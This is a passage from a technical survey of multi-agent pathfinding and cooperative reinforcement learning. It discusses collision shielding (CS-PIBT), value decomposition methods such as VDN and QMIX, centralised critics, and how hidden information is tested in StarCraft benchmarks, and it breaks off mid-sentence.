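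In the 2025 comparison, MATS-LP and Follower differed significantly on only one score, Cooperation, where MATS-LP did better. This fits the idea that simulating neighbouring agents helps in tight spaces. But MATS-LP was also given its neighbours' goals and used much more computation at each step, so the advantage may not come from the shared policy.

### Reading a neighbour's movements

An agent that cannot see a neighbour's goal can still learn about it by watching the neighbour move, which is called implicit communication. Suppose agent A watches agent B at a junction where one branch leads north and the other east. A considers B's goal equally likely to be on either branch, and knows that B steps towards its goal with probability 0.9 and the other way with probability 0.1, independently at each step. If B steps east, the probability that its goal is to the east rises to 0.9. After a second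 step east, it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If A needs the northern branch, it can now take it.

The accuracy of the inference depends on A's model of B. If B moved east to make room for an agent that A could not see, A's conclusion is wrong. A also needs memory to compare successive views. MAPF-GPT agents don't need memory for this because their input includes the last five actions. The input also includes the goal, so they have less to infer.

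Agents can also signal their intentions through movement. In the corridor, an agent that steps back as soon as it sees the other shows that it is giving way, so the other can keep going. This signal is a convention, because it works only if both agents have learned that a step back means giving way.

A team can succeed even when its agents infer nothing from each other's movements. The planning baseline in the 2022 paper *POGEMA* treats every agent in view as a fixed obstacle and plans a new path at each step. With 64 agents on a 32-by-32 map, it solved none of the tasks. Adding two rules raised this to 80%: an agent that finds no path steps to the neighbouring cell closest to its goal, and an agent that keeps moving back and forth between the same cells waits with probability 1/2. With 128 agents, the baseline with these rules solved only 22%. Agents disappeared when they reached their goals,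 so they could not block others there.

### What the simulator's collision rule tells the agents

The simulator receives every agent's chosen move before it carries out any of them, so its collision rule can also pass on information. Under the simplest rule, agents that choose the same cell all stay where they are. If an agent remembers trying to enter a free cell, and sees that it has not moved and the cell is still empty, it can conclude that a neighbour intended to enter the same cell, which it could not have seen beforehand.

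Vyaltsev and colleagues point out that waits can spread, because an agent forced to wait may block the one behind it. A blocked agent at the head of a queue of ten can therefore stop all ten in the same step. Robots with proximity sensors could imitate this rule fairly well by stopping when something is in front of them. The rule can cancel a move but never replaces it with another.

### How CS-PIBT works

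Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, introduced a form of collision shielding that does choose other moves. They call it CS-PIBT, after Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT), an existing planning algorithm. A learned policy gives a probability for each of an agent's five actions. Simple shielding uses only the action that the agent picked, whereas CS-PIBT can fall back on the other four. At every step it does the following:

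1. It puts each agent's actions in a random order in which likelier actions tend to come earlier.
2. It goes through the agents by priority. Agents far from their goals start with high priority, and an agent that reaches its goal drops to zero.
3. It gives each agent the first action on its list that does not lead into an obstacle, into a cell that another agent has reserved, or into a swap of places.
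4. If an agent that has no move yet is standing in the chosen cell, that agent must choose next, and it inherits the first agent's priority.
5. If the second agent has nowhere to go, the first gives up the cell and tries the next action on its list.

Suppose agent B is resting on its goal in a corridor and agent A, to its left, needs to get past. B's policy favours waiting. Simple shielding replaces A's move into B's cell with a wait every time, so neither agent moves. Under CS-PIBT, A has priority and reserves B's cell. B can no longer stay and may not swap places with A, so it moves right and A follows. B has left its goal to make way for a neighbour whose goal may be missing from B's observation. The shield has used A's intended move to change B's action, and has also determined which agent gives way.

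### What CS-PIBT does to the results

Veerapaneni and colleagues tested the CS-PIBT shield on MAGAT, a trained policy in which nearby agents exchange messages, without changing the policy. On a 32-by-32 map with 10% obstacles, the success rate rose from 0.42 to 0.97 with 100 agents and from 0 to 0.59 with 200. They also trained a much smaller network with no messages between agents, though its input included maps of distances to the goals of the four nearest agents. This network could handle only about ten agents with simple shielding, but with CS-PIBT it solved 92% of the tasks with 50 agents.

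The same group's later paper, *Work Smarter Not Harder*, gives reason to doubt that such scores reflect the policy. Veerapaneni and colleagues trained a policy in four minutes that, with CS-PIBT, far outperformed a recent method trained by reinforcement learning. With simple shielding, their policies did poorly on most maps. Part of their explanation is that a policy that always prefers the shortest way to its goal, combined with CS-PIBT, is the same as PIBT, which needs no learning and already beat the earlier learned methods. Their policy's results rose and fell with PIBT's from map to map, so it may have learned little beyond this greedy behaviour. They recommend that anyone who uses CS-PIBT also report PIBT's score.

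CS-PIBT can also change which method looks best. In *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Suzuki and Okumura (2026) ran several policies with and without CS-PIBT on the same 2,800 tasks. The table gives the success rates of three of these policies: Suzuki and Okumura's own small version of MAGAT, a fine-tuned MAPF-GPT, and HMAGAT, a successor to MAGAT that models groups of agents.

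| Policy | Without CS-PIBT | With CS-PIBT |
|---|---|---|
| MAGAT (small version) | 62.4% | 78.4% |
| MAPF-GPT-DDG | 55.0% | 80.2% |
| HMAGAT | 37.4% | 80.1% |

MAGAT goes from first place to last. More importantly, a 25-point gap shrinks to less than two points. Anyone who saw only the right-hand column would think the three policies were about equally good at making agents avoid one another.

Vyaltsev and colleagues found a similar effect. Without CS-PIBT, LC-MAPF had a success rate at least as high as every other learned method they tested, on all four types of map. With the shield, the largest MAPF-GPT model came first on random maps. But CS-PIBT made the same model do worse on mazes with few agents. Vyaltsev and colleagues suggest that the overridden moves enter the model's record of past actions and produce sequences unlike those in its training data. They leave the shield out of their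 main comparison, arguing that it is centralised and makes the learned policy hard to judge.

Veerapaneni and colleagues, by contrast, call CS-PIBT decentralised because only agents in conflict need to coordinate. Both descriptions can be right, since one program can run the procedure for the whole team or the agents can run it among themselves. If the agents run it, they have to exchange priorities and reservations, and *Work Smarter Not Harder* states that the shield needs local communication. The exchange may also extend beyond nearby agents. In a packed row of ten agents, the first can move forward only if the tenth has somewhere to go, and the tenth is well outside the first agent's view. Either way of running CS-PIBT therefore breaks a ban on messages, so a policy's score with the shield does not measure how well agents perform without communication.

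### What the robot trials show

Vyaltsev and colleagues also ran LC-MAPF on real robots in a maze built from 30-centimetre floor tiles. In their example, the unmodified trained policy controlled three robots, each with a laser scanner and an on-board computer. The researchers conclude that the approach is effective in the real world.

The trial did not reproduce the limits the agents are supposed to act under. The planner got the map directly from the simulation and the robots' positions from what Vyaltsev and colleagues describe as a centralised control architecture, in which all robots share state information. At each step, the robots turned towards their next cells, and none moved forward until all had finished turning. The team also removed the other robots from each robot's local obstacle map so that its navigation software would not try to steer around them, and left collision avoidance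 to the planner.

LC-MAPF relies on messages, so sharing data is consistent with its own rules. But the trial cannot show that the robots would have found their neighbours with their own sensors, or that the method would work over a poor connection. It supports the narrower claim that wheeled robots that have to rotate before they drive can carry out the moves the policy chooses on a grid.

PRIMAL's earlier trial had a similar gap. Two physical robots shared a model factory with two, and later three, simulated ones, and the physical and simulated robots had access to one another's positions. To support a claim that a method works on robots without communication, a trial would have to cut the link between them during the run, so that each robot's input came only from its own sensors or from data loaded before the start.

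## How does centralised training use the global state, and what remains when the agents act?

A robot limited to its own sensors and data loaded before the start may still use a policy trained by an algorithm that had access to every agent's position and goal. The 2022 paper *POGEMA* presents an environment that offers training algorithms this global state, which consists of the whole map and the positions and goals of all agents. When the agents act, all that remains of the training is the network weights. The weights don't contain the current episode's goals, but they can encode habits that suit the team, and these habits depend on how the algorithm used the global state.

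### One value for the team, one for each agent

Many of these algorithms build on Q-learning. A Q-value, Q(h, a), estimates the total future reward if an agent with history h takes action a. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ max Q(h′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, h′ is the history after the step, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Once the estimates are good, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

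In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns action values from its own history and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The method uses no global state. Its weakness is that the teammates are also learning, so an action that worked earlier may fail later even when the agent's own history is the same.

Value decomposition networks (VDN) also give each agent its own Q-function, but train the sum of them. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, set out the formulas for VDN and its successor QMIX. With local histories as inputs, VDN's is:

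Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

The algorithm compares Q_tot with the target for the whole team and corrects all the individual networks together. If two agents' values are 3 and 2, Q_tot is 5. With a target of 7, the algorithm uses the error of 2 to correct both networks. VDN in its basic form needs no global state, but its training is centralised because the sum requires every agent's value for the same moment.

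QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network f_s, whose weights depend on the global state s:

Q_tot = f_s(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f_s/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX requires that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, and it enforces this by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take the global state as input and output those weights, so one agent's value can count heavily in one state and hardly at all in another. According to *QMIX* (2018), feeding the state directly into the mixing network would be needlessly restrictive, because the team value could then never fall when a number in the state rose.

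The agents do not need the mixing network or the hypernetworks after training. Since Q_tot never falls when an individual value rises, the team maximises Q_tot if each agent picks the action with its own highest Qᵢ, which requires only hᵢ. The same property makes training tractable. For ten agents with five actions each, the algorithm finds the best joint action by comparing 50 individual values instead of nearly ten million combinations.

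A two-step game in *QMIX* shows the benefit of the extra flexibility. In the first step, one agent's action determines whether the pair plays game A or game B next. In game A, every pair of actions earns 7. In game B, the team earns 8 if both agents choose the second action, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN sums individual values, and its closest fit to game B gives the best pair of actions a value of 6.5. That is below 7, so agents trained with VDN choose game A. QMIX can represent the value of 8, so its agents choose game B and earn 8.

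Using the global state in training can also do harm. *QTRAN++* (2020) describes a one-step game with two equally likely states, in which the best joint action is (A, A) in one and (B, B) in the other. The agents cannot tell the states apart, so they need one policy that does well on average. VDN learns the average over both states and finds the best policy. QMIX sometimes sets the mixing weights for one state to zero, because this reduces its prediction error, and then learns only from the other. Which state it ignores depends on the initial weights.

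### A payoff table that mixing can get wrong

Two agents each choose A, B or C once, and the team receives the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing is hidden here, and two agents that have learned to play A will earn 8 without a word. Any failure comes from training.

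If training covers all nine pairs equally often, action A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3 on average, while B and C each earn −4. VDN estimates the payoff of a pair by adding one value per agent. The values that fit the table with the least squared error are −3.1 for A and −1.8 for B or C. These rate (A, A) at −6.2, pairs with a single A at −4.9 and the remaining pairs at −3.6. VDN therefore ranks the best pair in the table last, and the agents each choose B or C and earn 0.

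QMIX can represent more payoff tables, but it cannot represent this one either. For both agents to choose A, each must rank A highest. QMIX must then assign (A, B) a value at least as high as (B, B), although the true payoffs are −12 and 0. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the closest monotonic fit gives −12 to every pair that contains an A and 0 to the rest, so the team again misses the payoff of 8.

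Their example does not quite work. The fit they give has a squared error of 20² = 400. A fit that assigns 8 to (A, A) and −6 to each of the other eight pairs is also monotonic, has an error of 8 × 6² = 288, and leads both agents to the right action. The conclusion would hold if the best payoff were 6 instead of 8. The closest monotonic fit would then assign −8.4 to every pair that includes A, for an error of about 259, which is less than 288.

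*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) reports that trained QMIX networks nevertheless fail on the original table. A likely reason is that training starts with both agents acting at random, which makes A look like the worst action to each of them. Once training has settled on a fit that ranks A last, gradient descent does not reach the better fit, because every gradual path to it first increases the error.

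The problem is common in games of this kind. *QTRAN* (2019) tested VDN, QMIX and its own method on 310 random three-by-three payoff tables. VDN and QMIX failed to learn the best joint action on more than half of the tables that no monotonic function can represent. QTRAN learned it on all 310.

QTRAN and a later method, QPLEX, require only that the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action. On the table above, they estimated the value of (A, A) at 8.00 and 7.98. Rashid and colleagues keep the monotonic mixing but change how errors are weighted in the fit. They prove that the fit always selects the best joint action if errors on that action have full weight and all other errors have a small enough weight α. This weighting requires finding the best joint action, which is infeasible for large teams, so their practical algorithms approximate the weighting.

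### Policies with a critic

Instead of deriving actions from values, an actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, directly. A second network, the critic, estimates how well things are going. The difference between the outcome of a step and what the critic expected is the advantage:

Â = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

If Â is positive, the algorithm makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular version that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Let ρ be the new probability of agent i's action divided by the old one, πₙₑw(aᵢ | hᵢ)/πₒₗd(aᵢ | hᵢ). PPO maximises the average of

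min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing from making a successful action more than 1.2 times as likely in a single update.

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the critic global information, while independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent's critic only that agent's own history, hᵢ. In both methods the actor takes only hᵢ as input, so global information can reach a MAPPO agent only through the advantage estimate Â, a single number per step that raises or lowers the probability of the action taken. Neither method needs its critic after training.

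| Method | Information in training beyond the agent's own history | Discarded afterwards | Kept by each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | None, apart from the reward | Stored experience | Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) |
| VDN | All agents' values, as a sum | The sum | Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) |
| QMIX | All agents' values and the global state | Mixing network and hypernetworks | Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) |
| IPPO | None, apart from the reward | Local critic | πᵢ(aᵢ \| hᵢ) |
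| MAPPO | Global state or all agents' observations | Centralised critic | πᵢ(aᵢ \| hᵢ) |

### Why a better-informed critic need not help

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) collects claims from earlier papers that a critic with more information should train better agents, and shows that theory supports few of them.

They start with a critic that takes all agents' histories as input, and compare it with a critic that takes only agent i's history. If both are accurate, their values are related by

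Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ]

where h and a are the histories and actions of the whole team. The local critic's value is the average of the central critic's values over everything the teammates might have seen and done. The central critic can tell these cases apart, but agent i's policy cannot. Whenever the agent has history hᵢ, it must act in the same way in all of them, so the updates for the different cases average out. Lyu and colleagues prove that the expected update to the policy is exactly the same with either critic.

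The Climb Game, another three-by-three payoff table, illustrates this. The team earns 11 if both agents choose the first action and 5 if both choose the third, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. When both act at random, one agent's three actions are worth −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average. The third looks best, so both agents learn to choose it more often. A centralised critic learns that choosing the first action together is worth 11, but this doesn't lead the agents to do so, because the updates for the first action also include the −30. In 50 runs per method, teams with a centralised or decentralised critic ended up earning 5, while a single controller that chose both actions always earned 11.

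The central critic also makes the updates noisier. Suppose two agents make breakfast, one choosing cereal or pickles and the other milk or vodka. Cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka gives 1, and the other combinations give nothing. If the second agent chooses at random, an accurate local critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5, while the central critic assigns it 3 or 0, depending on the drink. The average is the same, but the value used in the updates now has a variance of 2.25 instead of 0.

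Another of their examples is a variant of the two-coin game from the start. Each agent has a random bit and must guess the other's, and the team earns 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. Each guess is right half the time, so every policy earns 0 on average. The local critic's estimate is always 0. The central critic has both bits, so its estimate is 10, 0 or −10, with a variance of 50, but this signal contains nothing the agents could use.

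### When a critic that sees only the state misleads

These results concern critics that take histories as input. Many methods use a critic that takes only the global state, which is shorter and easier to learn from. Lyu and colleagues prove that such a critic can push the policy in the wrong direction even when its values are accurate. It is safe if, for every joint history and joint action,

Q(h, a) = E[Q(s, a) | h]

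so that averaging the state's values over the states that fit the history gives the history's true value. This equation fails when the agents' prospects depend on what they have found out, because the state does not record that.

In the Dec-Tiger problem, two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, each agent can listen or open a door. If both listen, the team receives a reward of −2, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The reward is 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors.

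Suppose both agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. Once both have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain where it is, and opening the right-hand door together earns 19.93 on average. They are in a much worse position before they have heard anything. An accurate critic based on the state does not distinguish these two moments, because the tiger is in the same place in both. It values listening at −18.175 whatever the agents have heard and whichever door hides the tiger. Such a critic cannot reward agents for gathering information, because its input already includes the tiger's location.

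To remove the bias, Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and all the agents' histories. Its values, averaged over the possible states, then equal those of the joint-history critic. The paper describes MAPPO's critic as this type. In theory, critics of this type produce the noisiest updates. A local critic's updates have the least variance, a joint-history critic's have at least as much, and adding the state can only increase it.

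All of this assumes accurate critics, but critics are inaccurate during training because they must learn their values from experience while the policies keep changing. The local critic would give the steadiest updates if it were accurate, but it is the hardest to learn. A method that is worse in theory can therefore perform better in practice. In a predator-prey task, the critic that used both the state and the histories did best.

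Lyu and colleagues found that local critics and joint-history critics performed the same on most benchmarks, and that the local critic usually did better where they differed. On Dec-Tiger, teams trained with the joint-history critic stopped listening and opened a door agreed in advance, which avoids the loss of 100 but misses most of the possible gain. In a task where agents must catch a moving target together, the joint-history critic fell further behind the local critic when the grid grew from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12.

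Bias can even help by accident. In another task, two agents can push a heavy box to a near target for a reward of 10 or to a far one for 100. Teams with the biased state-based critic reached the far target, while teams with either history-based critic chose the near one.

### Independent learners on StarCraft and POGEMA

Experiments on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) made researchers doubt the need for centralised training. In SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only what is within its range. In 2020, de Witt and colleagues reported that independent PPO rivalled centralised methods on these tasks. The result was surprising because researchers expected independent learners to struggle as their teammates' policies kept changing.

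Later comparisons have mostly supported the result, but they haven't shown that independent learning is best. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2022 study of PPO by Yu and colleagues in which local critics again performed strongly. In Lyu and colleagues' own SMAC experiments, local and joint-history critics did about equally well. But when they tested different critic inputs for COMA, an older centralised-critic method, the version that used only the state did best in most scenarios.

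The global state helps on SMAC because it is a compact input that a critic can learn from quickly. Lyu and colleagues explain that the bias it introduces does little harm there because units beyond an agent's range rarely affect what the agent should do. This also makes IPPO's success less significant, since agents that need little information about distant teammates lose little by learning without it.

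In the first POGEMA experiments, by contrast, QMIX and VDN learned better policies than independent Q-learning (IQL). In their 2022 paper, Skrynnik and colleagues trained all three for 2 million steps on 8-by-8 maps with eight agents, the most crowded setting at that size. They take the result as a sign that the task requires cooperation, though the curves average only three runs.

The global state can't explain the whole gap, because VDN also beat IQL and standard VDN doesn't use the state. Part of the benefit probably comes from training the agents' values against a common target. The gap also doesn't show that the agents had to learn cooperation to succeed. In the same setting, the improved planning baseline described earlier solved 92% of the tasks, with each agent planning alone and following simple rules for getting unstuck.

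### Copying a central planner

Central knowledge can also enter as examples. MAPF-GPT, which imitates a central planner, never learns from a reward.

Andreychuk and colleagues generated 10,000 mazes and 2,500 maps with random obstacles, and used them to create 3.75 million tasks with 16, 24 or 32 agents. The planner, a version of LaCAM, had ten seconds per task, or up to 434 days in total. For each step of every agent's path, they reconstructed the agent's input and stored it with the planner's move. When inputs were identical, they kept only one example. Almost 40% of the planner's moves were waits, largely by agents that had reached their goals while others were still moving, so they removed 80% of the waits at goals. This left about 900 million examples from mazes and 100 million from random maps.

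After training, the agents no longer need the planner, but they have less information than the planner, which chose its moves with full information. Suppose two agents meet in a corridor, and the planner sends one of them back, choosing which based on traffic that neither agent can see. In the examples that look like this to the left-hand agent, it retreats half the time and advances the other half. The training method rewards the network for matching these frequencies, so the network gives each move a probability of 1/2. If the right-hand agent has learned the same probabilities and the two choose independently, they take different roles only half the time, whereas the planner always separated them. More examples would make the probabilities more accurate, but the agents still couldn't see the traffic.

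### Turning communicating agents into silent ones

The same difficulty arises when the teacher is a team of agents that can communicate. Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train such a team and a silent copy of it at the same time. The communicating agents learn with QMIX and exchange their networks' memories at every step, so each can use everything the team has observed. The silent agents learn to predict the communicating agents' actions from their own histories, a procedure called distillation.

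Ordinary distillation would leave the teachers free to rely on messages that their students will never receive. Wojtala and colleagues make two changes to prevent this:

- The communicating team controls all the action at first, and the silent team gradually takes over. The training data therefore come to include the situations that silent agents get themselves into.
- When the algorithm estimates the value of the next step, it assumes half the time that the silent policy will choose the action. A plan that falls apart without messages then looks less valuable to the teachers as well.

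The clearest test is Hallway, in which three agents start in separate corridors with 2, 6 and 10 positions and win only if they all step out of the end of their corridors at the same moment. Each agent sees its own position but not the others'. The table gives the share of test episodes won, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Messages when acting | Hallway episodes won |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | No | 9.7% |
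| CADP, which cuts communication off during training | No | 12.4% |
| Wojtala and colleagues' silent agents | No | 80.4% |
| Wojtala and colleagues' communicating agents | Yes | 96.1% |

Wojtala and colleagues also tried 13 CTDE algorithms on Hallway, including VDN, MAPPO, QPLEX and QTRAN, and none solved it. In principle, agents could solve the task without messages by all stepping out at step 12, provided that each can count and can delay until then. Silent agents that win four times in five must be using timing of some kind, because they have no other shared information. The earlier methods failed because random attempts almost never succeed, which left them with hardly any successes to learn from. Agents that have one another's positions find the solution far more easily, and they still use a version of it when the messages stop.

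The result is not very stable. Its standard deviation over the five runs is 22.5 percentage points, and the schedule for handing over control had to be tuned for this task. On one harder StarCraft map, the students won 90.5% of battles, slightly more than their teachers' 85.6%. On another, they won 63.2% compared with their teachers' 84.8%, and they did better without the two changes. On a third, the silent agents won 27.9%, the communicating agents 34.8% and QMIX 24.5%.

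### Training without the global state

By contrast, *MATES* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) keeps global information out of training as well as execution. Neither the policy nor the critic receives the global state or the other agents' actions.

They first train one agent alone, for example to find its way around a POGEMA map. Then they freeze this solo policy, put it in a world with other agents, and train a small network, the adapter, in front of it. The adapter takes the agent's usual observation oᵢ and its information about neighbours Nᵢ, and turns them into an observation of the kind that the solo policy already knows:

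πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, Nᵢ) = π_solo(aᵢ | C(oᵢ, Nᵢ))

The adapter C can, in effect, make the agent step aside by changing what the frozen policy observes of its surroundings. On POGEMA, the method trains 8,931 parameters during the multi-agent phase, compared with 121,542 for a full network.

This design separates an agent's individual skill from what it has learned about others. Abboud and Gal found that the solo policy alone did far better than random behaviour on all three of their tasks, but generally fell further behind the adapted policy as teams grew. The gap between the two policies is a better measure of learned coordination than the total score.

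The method's advantage over ordinary training is less certain. The abstract describes it as consistently better than multi-agent training from scratch, while the results section calls it competitive and says no baseline is best throughout. The confidence intervals are based on 30 test episodes, so they do not show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

MATES also centralises part of its training, because all agents share one adapter. On POGEMA, that adapter is trained on the experience of 64 agents. Amato counts parameter sharing as a way of adding centralised information to independent learners, and by that standard MATES is a form of CTDE. So are many experiments with "independent" PPO. A robot learning by itself would have one sixty-fourth of the experience, and the robots around it would not share its weights.

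### What a CTDE score shows about agents that must learn apart

A good score after centralised training proves that suitable local policies exist for the task, however much information the training algorithm used, as long as the simulator enforces the limits on the agents' observations and messages. A poor score is much weaker evidence that no such policies exist. Someone who saw only the 13 failures on Hallway might have wrongly concluded that silent agents cannot solve it.

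Decentralised execution does not test whether agents could have found these policies by themselves. Teams that have no simulator, or that meet conditions nobody simulated, have to learn while they work. A robot trained with QMIX can keep acting after it loses contact with the others, but it cannot keep learning in the same way, because the mixing network needs the global state and every agent's values. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests that agents with limited communication could send their values to a central manager and receive corrections. The exchange would take little data, but the agents would still need the link and the manager would still need to know the state. In POGEMA, the size of the state also changes with the map and the number of agents, so the 2022 paper warns that centralised methods have to train on exactly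 the kind of task they are meant for.

The best evidence here on agents that learn separately comes from Lyu and colleagues' independent actor-critic, which gives each agent its own policy and critic. It did as well as the joint-history critic on most tasks. Both failed on the Climb Game and the box-pushing task, where agents get the higher reward only if both change their behaviour together. The critic therefore often doesn't need central information, and adding it does not fix the coordination failures people most want it to fix.

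But even these agents learned from a team reward, which can depend on events that no single agent observes. An outside source would then have to send the reward to the agents. POGEMA's default reward avoids this problem because it depends only on whether an agent reaches its own goal.

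## Does hiding information from agents force them to reason about what they cannot see?

Agents may score well on a decentralised task without inferring anything about what they cannot see. The two main ways to check are to change what the agents observe and compare the scores, or to record trained agents and measure how closely their actions depend on their memories and on their teammates' observations.

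### Replaying a fixed list of actions

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has 14 battle scenarios in which agents that cannot send messages fight an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. Each scenario has the same armies and starting positions in every battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) asked whether agents need their observations at all under these conditions.

Hiding information does not force agents to reason about what they cannot see if the task always starts in the same state and each joint action always has the same effect. Suppose we run the best joint policy once and record each agent's action at every step. Agents that replay these actions pass through the same states and collect the same reward. They are following an open-loop policy, which depends only on the time step and the agent's identity, so it works equally well however much the task hides.

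Hiding the coins in the two-coin game matters only because they land randomly. Players who ignore their own coins and always answer "heads" win only when both coins land heads, which is 1/4 of the time. Players who name the side on their own coin win 1/2 of the time. If both coins landed heads in every game, players could always win by answering "heads" without looking at either coin.

Ellis and colleagues trained MAPPO and QMIX on SMAC with "blind" policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity, although the algorithms still had the global state during training. For comparison, they also trained policies that received the usual observations and the time step. The blind policies did worse overall, but blind MAPPO policies were as good as the sighted ones on four maps, and blind policies still won often on several others. There were only four maps on which neither algorithm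 learned a good blind policy, including "corridor", where six units must block a narrow passage against 24 enemies.

The policies still received some information about the enemies, though. SMAC's simulator gives each agent an action mask, a list of the actions it may take at that moment, which includes attacking an enemy only if that enemy is in range. Ellis and colleagues left the mask in place. A policy that prefers to attack enemy 3 and otherwise moves forward will therefore behave differently depending on where enemy 3 is, even though its network never receives the enemy's position. So the experiment shows that agents can win many of these battles with very little information, but not that they can win with none. The four failures also don't prove that agents need observations on those maps, since a winning sequence of actions may exist and be hard to find.

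In a second test, the researchers trained a new network to predict the Q-values of trained QMIX teams from inputs in which every feature of the observations and the state was set to zero. The typical error was below 10% of the average Q-value on seven of nine maps. One of the seven was "Corridor", where the error was about 8% even though blind policies failed. Predicting how well a battle is going at step 40 is evidently easier than knowing what to do then, so the low errors are weaker evidence than the wins by blind policies.

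### When hidden information matters to a team

Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent sees something that matters to a second agent's choice but that the second agent can neither see nor infer. An agent can ignore hidden information that does not affect its choice, and it needs no help from its teammates if it can infer the information from its own observations. If no agent can ever discover the information, the team has nothing to share. A deterministic task cannot meet the definition, because agents that know the time step already know what is happening.

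The two-coin game does meet this condition. A's guess is right only if it matches B's coin, which B can see and A cannot infer. The corridor in POGEMA also meets the condition when the agents first see each other, because each agent knows its own goal and the other's best move may depend on that goal.

SMAC contains little hidden information of this kind. Units can see further than they can shoot, and the armies start close together. An agent can simply move towards the fight and attack whatever comes into view.

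Even when partial observability is meaningful, agents that cannot communicate may have no way to infer what they cannot see. For example, no rule lets A guess B's coin correctly more than half the time. The definition covers tasks in which agents would benefit from each other's information, whether or not they can get any of it without messages.

### Random armies and starting positions

SMACv2 is a revised benchmark in which agents cannot win by replaying a fixed list of actions. Before each battle, the simulator randomly draws the starting positions and each unit's type. Two of the three types have a probability of 0.45 each, and the third has a probability of 0.1. In some battles the enemies mirror the team's positions on the other side of the map, and in others they surround the team. Sight and attack ranges vary by unit type, as they do in the full game.

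Blind policies failed on all 15 SMACv2 maps, even though they still had the action mask. With normal observations, the learning algorithms won roughly half of the battles between equal armies. MAPPO won nearly every battle on the five-unit maps when Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions, so those positions account for much of the difficulty.

However, an agent can need its observations without having to reason about what it cannot see. An agent that may start as any type of unit in any position has to observe what it is and where the enemies are, but its own view may contain all the information it needs. Ellis and colleagues also compared networks with and without memory on the five-unit maps. Memory helped, but the memoryless networks still learned reasonable policies. The researchers conclude that SMACv2 is difficult mainly because agents have to cope with many different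 battles, and less because information is hidden from them.

POGEMA would pass the blind-policy test for a similar reason. Its maps and goals vary, so an agent must at least observe the direction of its own goal. The improved planning baseline described earlier does this and did well in a crowded setting without inferring other agents' intentions.

### Hiding enemies from all but one agent

To make the hidden information matter, Ellis and colleagues added the extended partial observability challenge, in which six agents fight five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally from then on. For each of the other agents, the simulator draws once at random. With probability p, the agent can see that enemy whenever it is in range, and otherwise the enemy stays invisible to it. If the agent that first saw the enemy dies, the next one to have the enemy in range takes its place,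 and the simulator draws again for the others.

The recommended setting is p = 0, where only one agent at a time can see each enemy. At p = 1, every agent sees every enemy in its range. Agents do best when they concentrate their fire on one enemy, so they need to know which enemies their teammates can attack.

QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving several tasks at p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0. Results at p = 0.5 were close to those at p = 0. The gap was generally smaller for QMIX. Since the agents have the same task and differ only in what they can see, this is good evidence that the hidden information matters.

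The researchers had to make two changes to produce the gap. With the action mask in place, p made little difference. One reason may be that the mask reveals what the observation hides, since an agent that is allowed to attack an enemy can infer that the enemy is in range. The researchers explain it differently, saying that the mask encourages agents to favour attacks because the simulator blocks impossible ones. They removed the mask for this challenge, so an order to attack an enemy out of range does nothing. They also gave the team a sixth agent, because five-against-five battles were so hard that choosing the right target hardly mattered.

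Ellis and colleagues see the remaining gap as room for algorithms that learn to communicate implicitly. For example, an agent could infer from a teammate's movements that an enemy is nearby. But nobody has established how much of the gap a silent team could close. In the two-coin game, silent players cannot recover any of the benefit of seeing both coins, however well they reason. A low score at p = 0 may therefore reflect poor reasoning or a lack of anything to reason from. Telling these two explanations apart would require a silent policy that does well at p = 0, or a proof that none exists.

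### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues audited a much wider range of tasks and found that reactive policies often match policies with memory. They trained independent PPO and MAPPO with and without recurrent memory, repeating every training run with ten random seeds. The agents did not share parameters. For each scenario, they paired runs that differed only in whether the agents had memory, and tested whether the runs with memory tended to earn more reward.

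They also used measures based on entropy, which is the average uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. Let hᵢ be agent i's history before the current step, oᵢ its current observation and aᵢ its action. The measure of history use is

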